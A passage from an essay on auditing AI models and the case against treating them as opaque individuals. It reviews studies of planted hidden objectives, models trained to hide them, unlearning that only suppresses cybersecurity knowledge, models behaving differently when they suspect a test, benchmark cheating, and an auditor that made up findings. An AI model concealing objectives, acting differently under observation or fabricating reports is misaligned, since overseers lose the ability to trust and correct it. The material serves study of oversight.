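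*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which four teams tried to find a model's objective without knowing how researchers had trained the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team had only black-box access, meaning it could send messages and read the replies, and it did not find the objective.

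The game is good evidence that more access helps, but it can't show which kind of access made the difference. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data, which included documents that described the planted flaws outright. Because only one team was in the black-box group, skill or luck could also have affected the result.

A later experiment on the same model comes closer to isolating the value of access to internals. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. The better the rebuilt activation matches the original, the more information the text must contain. AI agents that could read these texts found the cause of the model's behaviour more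 effectively than agents with other tools, and could do so without the training data.

The texts can contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a text might mention a king who doesn't appear in the passage. The researchers found that the texts usually get the theme right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. An auditor should therefore treat the texts as leads to check by other means.

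### Inventive questions against internal tools

One model with one hidden objective is a small basis for general conclusions. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model always gives Anthropic's researchers positive feedback but treats everyone else normally. Another fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers needed to pass the tests.

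Each behaviour had four versions. Half of the models learned it from example conversations, and half from invented documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess. The milder training had them practise answers that revealed nothing, and the tougher training also penalised confessions.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in each condition it had one additional tool. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times and counted an audit as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

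| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another AI model that writes many varied inputs. Without it, the same three techniques scored no better than ordinary chat. None of the three needs access to activations or weights, but they need more control over the model's input than a chat window gives.

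The effect of the internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. For models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. After the tougher concealment training, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

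Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user mentioned specific legislation. In one version, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits when it could only chat, and in 8 of 16 when it could also see active features, some of which concerned AI governance and regulation. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 audits with raw text and the helper.

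A tool can also produce good evidence that the agent fails to use. For the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder listed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Steering towards honesty was counterproductive, because steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them.

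*AuditBench* is the strongest evidence against assuming that internal access makes audits better, but it doesn't show that a model's internals contain less information than its answers. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might learn more from a list of features. Counting an audit as a success if any of ten guesses was right also hides false alarms, which matter a great deal when an auditor has to decide whether a model is safe to release. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark didn't test whether the agent could recognise a model without one.

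### Comparing a model with its earlier self

In their second paper, published in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether individual neurons could help auditors. They chose neurons by looking at the passages that activate each one most and at the words it adds to the output. Trained classifiers usually detect harmful text better, so an auditor who already has labelled examples should usually train one. But neurons need no training or labelled examples, so she can use them to look for a new kind of problem on the day she thinks of it.

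Neurons were more useful for finding out what fine-tuning had changed. An auditor can run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and see which neurons respond differently. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, reports that Shone and Dunlap collected 68 fine-tuned models, of which 58 had a hidden behaviour and 10 were clean controls. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each set of tools, without being told what the audited model had learned.

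| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | 40% |
| Also steering along the direction that fine-tuning had changed most | 61% |
| Also readings from individual neurons | 75% |

One model talked about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the model's answers. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it in all three attempts. This is the kind of fault Casper and colleagues had in mind, because a black-box tester would have had to guess both the year and the subject.

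Several differences could explain why internal tools did so much better here than in *AuditBench*. Opus 5.5 is a much stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5, and most *AuditBench* models had been deliberately made harder to question. The auditor here could also compare the model with its original version, whereas the internal tools in *AuditBench* mostly examined the finished model alone. An auditor from outside the company could make that comparison only if the developer also provided the original version.

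Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find this way. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that training on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text. Adding this shift to the activations made the model write text similar to its training material. A fault that develops over months of varied training may leave no such trace, so a success rate of 75% on planted faults probably overstates how well auditors would do with natural ones.

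### Knowledge that only looked deleted

Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to break into computer systems. To check this "unlearning", they commonly give the model multiple-choice questions. With four options, a model that knows nothing gets about 25% right by guessing. Some of the 23 unlearned models that Shone and Dunlap examined scored close to that on 1,987 cybersecurity questions, so a developer who relied on this test would have approved them.

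Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers. The models had stopped choosing the right letter after unlearning, but 14 of the 23 still gave the highest probability to the correct answer for most of the questions they had answered correctly before.

This second test needs only output probabilities, so grey-box access is enough. Internal access showed how the methods concealed the knowledge and revealed some cases that the probabilities had not. One group of methods lets the model compute the answer, then suppresses it just before the output by strengthening a set of neurons that are active for all text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state returned some suppressed answers to first place.

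Other methods work more like a backdoor, in that text about cybersecurity triggers a disruption of the model's computation. With two of them, K-FADE and CUT, the correct answer had the highest probability in only 32–47% of cases, which suggested that much of the knowledge was gone. When the researchers removed a single direction from the activations, this rose to 72–84%. Removing one direction is unlikely to supply the answers to hundreds of technical questions by accident, so most of this knowledge must still have been in the weights.

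The researchers also edited the neurons involved in recalling that García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, after which the model instead named Borges, another famous Latin American writer. For 15 of 18 test facts, they had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to erase the fact.

Reliably blocking a model's knowledge may be all the developer needs if outsiders can reach the model only through a chat window. But once the developer releases the weights, anyone with the skills can remove the block. Whether an unlearned model passes should therefore depend on who will have access to it. The multiple-choice test can't distinguish a model whose knowledge is blocked from one that has forgotten it.

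### Testing a model that suspects a test

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned the model's activations into text and found cases where it seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. Nobody can check such a belief directly, but the researchers found these signs more often in tests than in real conversations, and less often after making the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the readings were accurate.

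More of a model's reasoning may now be missing from its written output. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 measures test awareness in transcripts of an automated audit. An investigator with internal tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus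 5. The result also applies to the more widely available Fable 5.2, because *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

cheema objects that the card hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. In those transcripts, the model might have refused to sabotage a project only because it suspected a test, or it might have made a harmless choice about how to phrase a reply. The 43% doesn't distinguish between the two.

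Developers can use steering to check whether a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. The developer derives a direction by contrasting prompts that look like tests with similar prompts that look real, then compares the model's behaviour in a risky scenario with and without that direction subtracted. Suppose, hypothetically, that the model misbehaves in 2% of runs normally, in 9% with the direction subtracted, and in 2% after a random edit of the same size. The developer would then have good reason to think that the model had been behaving well partly because it recognised the test.

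Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic intervened on the model's internals to suppress its awareness of being tested, and in some scenarios the model misbehaved more often. Prompts are a poor substitute for this kind of intervention. A tester can easily make a model more suspicious by telling it that it's in a benchmark, but assuring it that nobody is testing it might also raise its suspicion.

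An unchanged rate is harder to interpret, because the edit may have failed to remove the suspicion. The developer should check separately that the signs of it are gone. A higher rate is also ambiguous, because the edit may have weakened the model's general caution too, and side effects like this can spoil any intervention.

Steering can also show whether a model is withholding something. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. Suppressing a single feature related to refusal raised accuracy to 93%, which showed that the model still had access to the right answers and that this feature had kept it from giving them.

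This works only if the tester has the right direction. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction built from six general questions, following a method Anthropic had published for detecting backdoored models, worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the actual trigger did better, but a tester who already knew the trigger would have little need to search for the backdoor.

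Developers also use internal readings to trace ordinary faults before release. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation the user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". The readings suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to a batch of faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The fault was visible in the outputs, but the internal readings shortened the search for its cause.

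### AI agents as inspectors

AI agents carried out the audits in both *AuditBench* and Shone and Dunlap's study. In the latter, Opus 5.5 also judged the results by comparing each report with a description of what the model had learned. Agents can run hundreds of audits under the same conditions, which human teams could not do, but the results then measure the tool and the agent together.

Tan and colleagues tested AI agents on one of the skills involved, finding a feature for a given concept. Ten agents each worked on 20 concepts, from languages to tax documents, without internet access. The overall score averages how prominent the chosen feature is, how well it distinguishes the concept and how well it steers the model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did best of the agents with 65.8, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 65.4. Features that experts chose scored 85.6.

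Besides choosing features that steered poorly, the agents often misread their own measurements and had trouble separating a text's subject from its format. For now, a person should check an agent's conclusion about what a feature does, particularly before intervening on it. These weaknesses may not last long, since agents with greater general ability usually did better on this test (a rank correlation of 0.80) and developers have since released stronger models.

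An automated auditor can also invent problems. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models. It learned to make up findings when rewarded for alarming ones, and to state conclusions it had not established when rewarded for identifying a planted behaviour. They got better results by comparing pairs of audits and by making half of the models in training harmless. The resulting auditor matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 overall and scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false alarms. Its most common approach was to change one circumstance at a time and compare the answers, instead of pressing the model to confess.

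### What an audit can certify

An auditor with internal access can establish that a particular fault exists and often identify its cause. She can also show that a supposed repair has failed, as Shone and Dunlap did with most of the unlearned models. These findings are as reliable as the experiments behind them, and others can repeat those experiments on the same weights.

An auditor can't certify that a model has no hidden faults. The value of a clean result depends on how often the audit misses faults. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden fault and auditors never raise a false alarm. The table applies the success rates from the experiments above to this invented case.

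| Audit | Share of hidden faults found | Chance of a hidden fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | – | 10% |
| Average over all tools, hardest *AuditBench* models | 22% | 8.0% |
| Outputs only, Shone and Dunlap | 40% | 6.3% |
| Steering and neuron readings, Shone and Dunlap | 75% | 2.7% |

The best audit removes almost three quarters of the risk in this example, but about one in every 37 models that pass is still faulty. The true figure would be worse if natural faults are harder to find than planted ones, or if a capable model could hide its faults better than the models in the experiments could.

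Developers' own conclusions have the same form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about, and lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than it believes. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low". Anthropic made the change because a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests outweighed part of the reassurance from earlier audits.

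An internal audit of a model doesn't cover the whole product. Filters, standing instructions and connected tools can introduce faults that are absent from the weights, or block harmful answers that the model would give. Auditors therefore have to run Cen and Alur's crash tests on the complete system even after a thorough inspection of the model. They also have to repeat the audit when the model changes. As Casper and colleagues point out, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety training, so a company that fine-tunes an audited model can't rely on the original result.

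## Whether an AI system should be treated as an opaque individual

An auditor who resets neurons or subtracts a direction from the activations treats a model as a mechanism. Most people who use AI treat it more like a new colleague. They ask it questions, give it instructions, watch how it does and trust it accordingly, without ever opening it. In other words, they treat it as an opaque individual. The argument against doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

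1. People deal with one another this way because they cannot open, copy, reset or temporarily alter another person.
2. AI systems allow all four operations.
3. What these operations reveal matters for the quality of a system and for control over it.
4. A design that hides them therefore gives up something people need.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, similarly argue that people should demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers, because algorithms are often easier to inspect and change, and because designers are responsible for what they build. They are replying to John Zerilli and colleagues (2019), who argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that this is an unjustified double standard.

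### Why people don't open one another

Zerilli and colleagues point out that human decisions are opaque too. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) gives the example of a hiring committee. Its members explain a choice by what they believed about the candidates and how those beliefs fitted their goal of finding the right one. They don't explain what happened in their brains, and nobody asks them to. Zerilli and colleagues think that if such reasons are enough for a committee, similar reasons should be enough for an algorithm.

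This shows what people settle for when they have no alternative, but they use what they know about the mechanism when they know something about it. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention coprolalia, a neurological symptom that makes a person swear involuntarily. Someone who knows about the symptom attributes the swearing to it rather than to a wish to insult.

The first premise is still incomplete, because people also have rights. Günther and Kasirzadeh suggest in a note that privacy may protect people, but not machines, from intrusive inspection. For example, an employer with a perfect brain scanner would still need an employee's permission to use it.

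Society also has substitutes for inspecting people's minds. A hospital that hires a surgeon relies on her licence, her references and the fact that she could lose her career by lying. These safeguards work because she remains the same person throughout her career. An AI model may have excellent test results, but it has no career to lose, and the references for one version may not apply to the next. A hospital that treats a model like a surgeon gives up inspection without gaining most of the safeguards that replace it for people.

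### What the individual is

It isn't obvious what the individual would be in an AI system. It could be the weights, one running copy of the model with the text it has processed, or the character the model presents, such as a patient tutor. The four operations apply differently to each, and an engineer with white-box access can do much more than a user with a chat window.

| The individual | With white-box access | Through a chat window |
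|---|---|---|
| The weights | Read, copy and edit them; restore a saved version | Nothing; the developer may replace them at any time |
| One running copy | Read and change its activations; rerun it from any point | Start again; on some services, edit an earlier message or request another answer |
| The character | Strengthen or suppress directions linked to it | Ask for a different manner or role |

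Users of a closed model can therefore reset a running copy, and they can roughly duplicate it by pasting the same text into several conversations. This is more than they can do with a person, since a manager can't ask an employee the same question 20 times and get 20 first reactions. But these users can't inspect the model's internals, and they can change its behaviour only by changing what they write.

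Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how much running copies of the same model differ. In one of their settings, a model reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which one player secretly works against the others, and estimates the probability that a certain player is the werewolf. They had the model reason about each case five separate times, then continued each piece of reasoning five times and asked for a probability. This gave 25 answers per case from copies with the same weights and evidence.

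The piece of reasoning a copy started with accounted for about half of the variation in these answers. Answers from one copy still helped to predict those of another, though usually less well than answers from the same copy. Asking a chatbot whether it would hide a mistake therefore provides some information about the model, but part of the answer is specific to that conversation. By contrast, a fault that an engineer finds in the weights is present in every copy.

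A colleague usually remembers a correction, but Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) explain in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* that language models don't learn directly from their conversations, so a user's correction usually disappears when the conversation ends. The developer can also replace the model overnight, and the user's experience with the old model may then mislead her.

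The second premise is thus true of AI systems themselves, but not of the access most people have to them. Unlike a surgeon's skull, a model is closed only if a company decides to close it. The company may have good reasons, such as preventing theft, but it still has to weigh them against what users and auditors lose.

### Predicting a system by its beliefs and goals

Someone could accept all this and still doubt that looking inside a system is worth the effort. The best grounds for this doubt come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways of predicting what a system will do.

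- From the physical stance, a person works out the result from the system's material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner.
- From the design stance, she assumes that the system will do what its designers built it to do. She can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.
- From the intentional stance, she treats the system as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

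People use the intentional stance on one another all the time, and it also works on chess computers. A player can't calculate the program's next move from its code during a game. But she can assume that it "wants" to win and "knows" the rules, which narrows dozens of legal moves down to perhaps half a dozen sensible ones. Dennett argues that this is often the only practical method.

He also thinks it picks out something real. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they see only the movements, they miss that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Similarly, an engineer could trace every activation in a chess-playing network and miss that it was protecting its queen.

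In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett counts any system that people can predict with the intentional stance as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about a system's real nature. Dennett makes the stronger claim in *True Believers* that any system the strategy reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense. The difference hardly matters to a designer, who needs to know how well the strategy predicts in either case.

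Smolin and Wilder tested this on language models using Werewolf, decisions about whether to test patients for kidney disease, and forecasts of the results of social science experiments. In each setting, they gave every model 16 questions about each of 500 cases, three about how likely something was and 13 that required a decision. They used one group of answers to infer the model's degree of belief in each case as a single number, and used that number to predict the other group.

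Some of the decisions posed the same problem in different words. In one version, the model should recommend a test if the chance of disease is above 20%. In another, a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. In the third, the model can accept a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one point if not. A model that estimates a 25% chance of disease should answer yes in all three.

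For highly capable models, the inferred belief put pairs of answers in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse, and many of them were more reluctant when the decision was framed as a bet. For the best models, the answer to a direct question about the probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. So for questions of this kind, an observer can predict a capable model's decisions quite well by asking it what it thinks.

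However, these were single decisions about patients, games and experiments. The models had no reason to conceal their estimates, and nobody asked how they had reached them. Attributing beliefs to a model is harder when it is suspected of deception. Whether a false answer is a lie depends on what the model believes, and the model may be playing a role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds the intentional stance helpful in general but warns that it can be significantly harder to apply to language models than to humans or animals.

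Dennett himself would change stances when something breaks. To predict what an alarm clock will do when full of liquid helium, he goes back to physics. Günther and Kasirzadeh apply the same idea to the Lion Air crash of a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. From the intentional stance, the aircraft's stabilising software "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to push the nose down. This is a fair description of the behaviour, but it omits what an engineer most needs to know, which is that the software relied heavily on one faulty sensor.

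A defender of Zerilli and colleagues could answer that reasons are enough as long as a system works properly, but people usually examine a system because they don't know whether it does. Before the crash, an account of the software's beliefs and goals would have sounded sensible.

### What a model can report about itself

People usually find out why a colleague did something by asking her. Her answer may be wrong, since psychologists have shown that people often invent explanations of their own behaviour. Language models do this too. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues showed models a series of multiple-choice questions whose correct answer always came first. The models then favoured the first option in new questions but generally gave other reasons for their choices. When researchers planted hints in prompts, models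 used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) separates two properties of a good self-report. It is faithful if it matches what the model does, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. Suppose a model ranks loan applicants mainly by income and reports doing so. The report is faithful, but the model may produce it only because its training data contained many descriptions of how banks lend, in which case the report isn't grounded. If further training made the model rely on postcodes instead, it might still report using income.

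A user can't tell from a model's task performance whether its reports about its decisions are faithful. In one study, a model's performance on a decision task improved only moderately between two stages of training, to a correlation of 0.92 with the target. Over the same period, the match between its reports and its decisions rose sharply, to 0.83, although the training included no self-reports. To test whether the reports were grounded, the study located and compared the internal mechanisms behind the decision and the report, which a user can't do through a chat window. A shared immediate cause is evidence that the reports are grounded.

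*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines two kinds of experiment that seemed to show models reporting on their own activations. In the first kind, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model some examples and ask it to sort new sentences. Models did well, but the groups often matched something visible in the sentences, such as whether they described unethical behaviour. When Singh and colleagues based the groups on an arbitrary direction in the activations, accuracy fell almost to what the model would get by always naming the larger group.

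The second kind comes from a 2025 study by Lindsey. He added the direction for a concept to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models, and they detected the change in a substantial share of cases. Singh and colleagues object that a model could pass this test by detecting only that something was unusual. They added a condition that used the prompt to push the model towards the concept, without editing the activations directly. Four open-weight models frequently reported edited activations in this condition also, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish such edits from the effect of the prompt.

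Even a model that passed the harder test might not be examining itself. Singh and colleagues point out that a one-line rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations were unusually large. The rule would often be right, but it wouldn't involve self-knowledge in any interesting sense.

Other results are more favourable. Singh and colleagues cite work by Binder and colleagues in which a fine-tuned model predicted its own behaviour better than another model that had the same information about that behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh several factors by random amounts, and the models reported these amounts accurately. So a model can have information about itself that an outsider lacks. But it may have stored this information during training, so the results don't show that it monitors its own processing while it answers.

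Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient, which leaves open whether some models can introspect. They could not repeat Lindsey's test on the original Claude model because it isn't accessible outside Anthropic. If a closed model gives a convincing account of its own processing, outsiders can check whether the account fits the model's behaviour but not whether it is grounded in that processing.

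This is the best support for the third premise. The evidence from auditing experiments is more mixed, since auditors sometimes found more planted faults by asking clever questions than by using internal tools. People can answer some questions about a model without inspecting its internals, but they need to inspect them to find out whether the model's account of its own reasoning is related to that reasoning.

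### Teammates and tools

*Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024) reviews how designers think about people working with AI. Shneiderman, whose rules for ordinary software Schmidt and Herrmann adapted, prefers to call AI systems tools, or "supertools". He wants the user to preview an action, choose and start it, and then manage how the system carries it out. In his view, high automation and high human control usually belong together. He fears that the word "teammate" encourages designers to build systems that imitate people instead of using what computers do best. Sarkar also supports treating AI as a tool, and remarks that nobody speaks of a carpenter collaborating with a hammer.

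Critics reply that the standard examples of such tools, including digital cameras and GPS devices, do much simpler work than people want from AI teammates. They also deny that a teammate has to resemble a human. In 2007 Groom and Nass set strict criteria for teammates, including sharing mental models and putting the group's needs before their own. Others require only that a system can make decisions in its field, respond to new problems and coordinate with people.

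McCarthy finds the teammate metaphor particularly compelling. Humans have worked in teams for about 200,000 years, so a machine with team skills should fit their habits. He also expects users to treat AI systems as teammates whatever designers intend, because people are polite even to very basic computer programs.

He is probably right about users. But their habits are a reason to design considerate systems, such as ones that choose a good moment to interrupt, not a reason to hide the internals. The metaphor even supports showing them, because teams work better when their members have a similar picture of the task. People have to guess at a human colleague's picture, whereas the TalkTuner dashboard lets a user read part of the chatbot's picture of her and correct it.

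The metaphor does more harm when it leads people to stop checking. Saßmannshausen and Wagener cite a study in which recruiters with a better AI system made worse decisions than recruiters with a weaker one or none, apparently because they had let the system take over. They conclude that generative AI is not accurately described by ideas from either ordinary machines or human teamwork, and recommend relying on experience with a system instead of analysing its internals. This is sensible advice for most users, who lack the access and training to do such analysis, but specialists can now learn a good deal from examining a model's neurons.

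Other researchers avoid both metaphors and measure what people and machines achieve together. McCarthy mentions a 2019 study in which chemists predicted certain properties of compounds correctly about 66% of the time and a machine about 72%. When the chemists used their intuition to guide which data the machine gathered, accuracy rose to about 76%. The chemists contributed by changing what the machine did, which is closer to intervening than to talking with a teammate.

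### Handlers

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) proposes that people who work with opaque AI in war or medicine should regard themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with dogs. Wood argues that trust has never required transparency, and that familiarity matters more. People trust other people without seeing into their minds, and a dog's owner may trust it more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about why dogs behave as they do.

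Wood draws on research by Malle and Ullman, who found that people who say they trust someone can mean that the person is reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. An opaque targeting system could prove capable and reliable by working under a wide range of test conditions. If it also held back whenever civilians might be in danger, people might reasonably call it ethical. Wood doubts that an AI system could be sincere.

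A handler would work with the system from its training onwards, learn what data it was trained on and try to trick or break it. In the field she would decide when to let it act and answer for the results. Afterwards she would help technicians find faults, and she would have a say in any retraining. Few customers of a closed chatbot have this much access, so the proposal is less of a defence of opacity than it first appears. Wood also accepts that explanations of a system's behaviour could help a handler who already knows the system well, although they might make her less alert to her own doubts.

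Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits. A dog's mistake is usually specific to one situation, whereas an AI system's mistake may reveal a fault in the whole system, and the same software may be running on many weapons at once. Handlers may also become too attached to these systems. Wood mentions a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. He says that AI systems are not agents, "at least, not yet", but still wants handlers to see them as collaborators, which makes the attachment he warns about more likely.

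Familiarity is also a reliable guide only if the system stays the same and meets situations like those the handler has seen. An update can change the system without changing its name. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less often when it could tell from its prompt that it was in a benchmark. A handler who gets to know such a system during exercises may learn mainly how it behaves during exercises. She could detect this from internal readings, much as a dog handler watches for signs of fear, but only if the designers have made those readings available.

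Herrmann's position lies between the teammate view and Shneiderman's. He accepts that AI can act and develop on its own, which he says separates him from Shneiderman. But he wants people to be able to intervene rather than have to rely on conversation and trust.

This also gives them better grounds for trust. Herrmann wants to avoid both too much trust, which leads to accidents, and too little, which creates needless checking. Trials like the plant operator's with her pump help people find the right level of trust. He also suggests that employees decide for themselves before they look at the AI's proposal, so they notice disagreements. Neither practice requires people to regard the system as a mere tool. A system that works alone for a day can still be open to inspection, and even a simple thermostat can be sealed shut.

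### If AI systems had interests

Some people may object on moral grounds to inspecting or changing the internals of AI systems. If a system could suffer, or had wishes that mattered for its own sake, changing its internals might wrong it, as secretly drugging a person would. Günther and Kasirzadeh's remark about privacy supports a similar objection. If rights are part of why people don't inspect one another, machines with similar rights would deserve similar protection.

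Human-like behaviour is weak evidence of such interests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns against mistaking increasingly sophisticated behaviour for proof that a model has real intentions. People's sympathy is also an uncertain guide. McCarthy cites research showing that people who are generally more inclined to see human qualities in things are more likely to worry about the well-being of non-human entities. This evidence does not prove that AI systems have no interests now or that they never will.

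If AI systems had interests, people would need a justification for altering them, which is different from a ban. Suppressing one feature during one run would probably be easier to justify than retraining, which developers do routinely and which changes a model permanently. An objection to altering AI systems would also have to specify whether the interests belong to the weights, to each running copy or to the character, because an edit that leaves one unchanged may affect another. And since a model's statements about itself are such uncertain evidence, anyone who takes the possibility of interests seriously has a reason to want researchers to examine its internals.

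### Where the stance still works

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule operations. A nurse asks why it moved a patient from Tuesday to Thursday, and it answers that the surgeon is away on Tuesday. She checks the calendar and confirms this. The answer is useful whatever happened inside the network, because it pointed her to a fact that justifies the decision. She can also give the agent instructions, and predict what it will do by assuming that it wants full operating theatres and knows who is on leave. For these purposes, treating it like a colleague is efficient and mostly harmless.

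She then asks whether the patient's insurance played any part, and the agent says no. A calendar can't confirm this, because the question is about the process that led to the decision. The agent's answer is weak evidence, however honest it sounds and however well the agent has worked so far. A friendly interview and a good trial month are also weak evidence for a hospital that wants to approve the agent for unsupervised use. In both cases, people need tests that don't depend on the agent's account of itself.

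The hospital could start by testing the system from outside, changing the insurance status in a few hundred old cases and comparing the schedules. If the schedules differ, the hospital needs someone, not necessarily the nurse, who can find the cause inside the model and suppress it until the developer has fixed the model. If the design gives nobody access to the model's internals, the hospital can do roughly what it could do with an unsatisfactory employee, which is to give clearer instructions, supervise more closely or end the arrangement.

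## Who may look inside and who may intervene

Whether a hospital can find and suppress a bias inside its scheduling agent depends first on how it obtained the model. If it rents a closed model, only the developer can trace the bias to a cause inside the network. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, its specialists can try this themselves. The table compares what four groups can usually access.

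| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, activations, training data and usage records | The same, except for records of copies that others run |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the developer grants or the law compels | Weights and activations, but often not the training data |
| Company that deploys the model | Inputs, standing instructions, its own filters and the outputs; sometimes fine-tuning through the developer's service | Also weights and activations, if it runs the model itself |
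| End user | Her own inputs and the answers | The same, unless she runs the model herself |

A developer that releases a model's weights lets the companies that deploy the model decide who can access its internals. A nurse who uses a hospital's agent gains little from this, because she sees the same chat window whether or not the weights are released, until the hospital builds her a better interface.

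Auditors of closed models need permission to inspect them. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. Laws can change this, and the European Union now has rules on oversight and access.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it. Article 14 covers human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives its wording as of July 2026.

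Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

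Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column shows what might satisfy each point for software that ranks job applications.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Possible measure for hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it and detect anomalies | Published error rates and a chart of rejections by group |
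| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely on the output too much | Training and a reminder on the screen |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available | A note on which parts of the application lowered the score |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A button that puts a rejected applicant back on the list |
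| (e) | Intervene in the operation or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | A stop button that holds all pending rejections |

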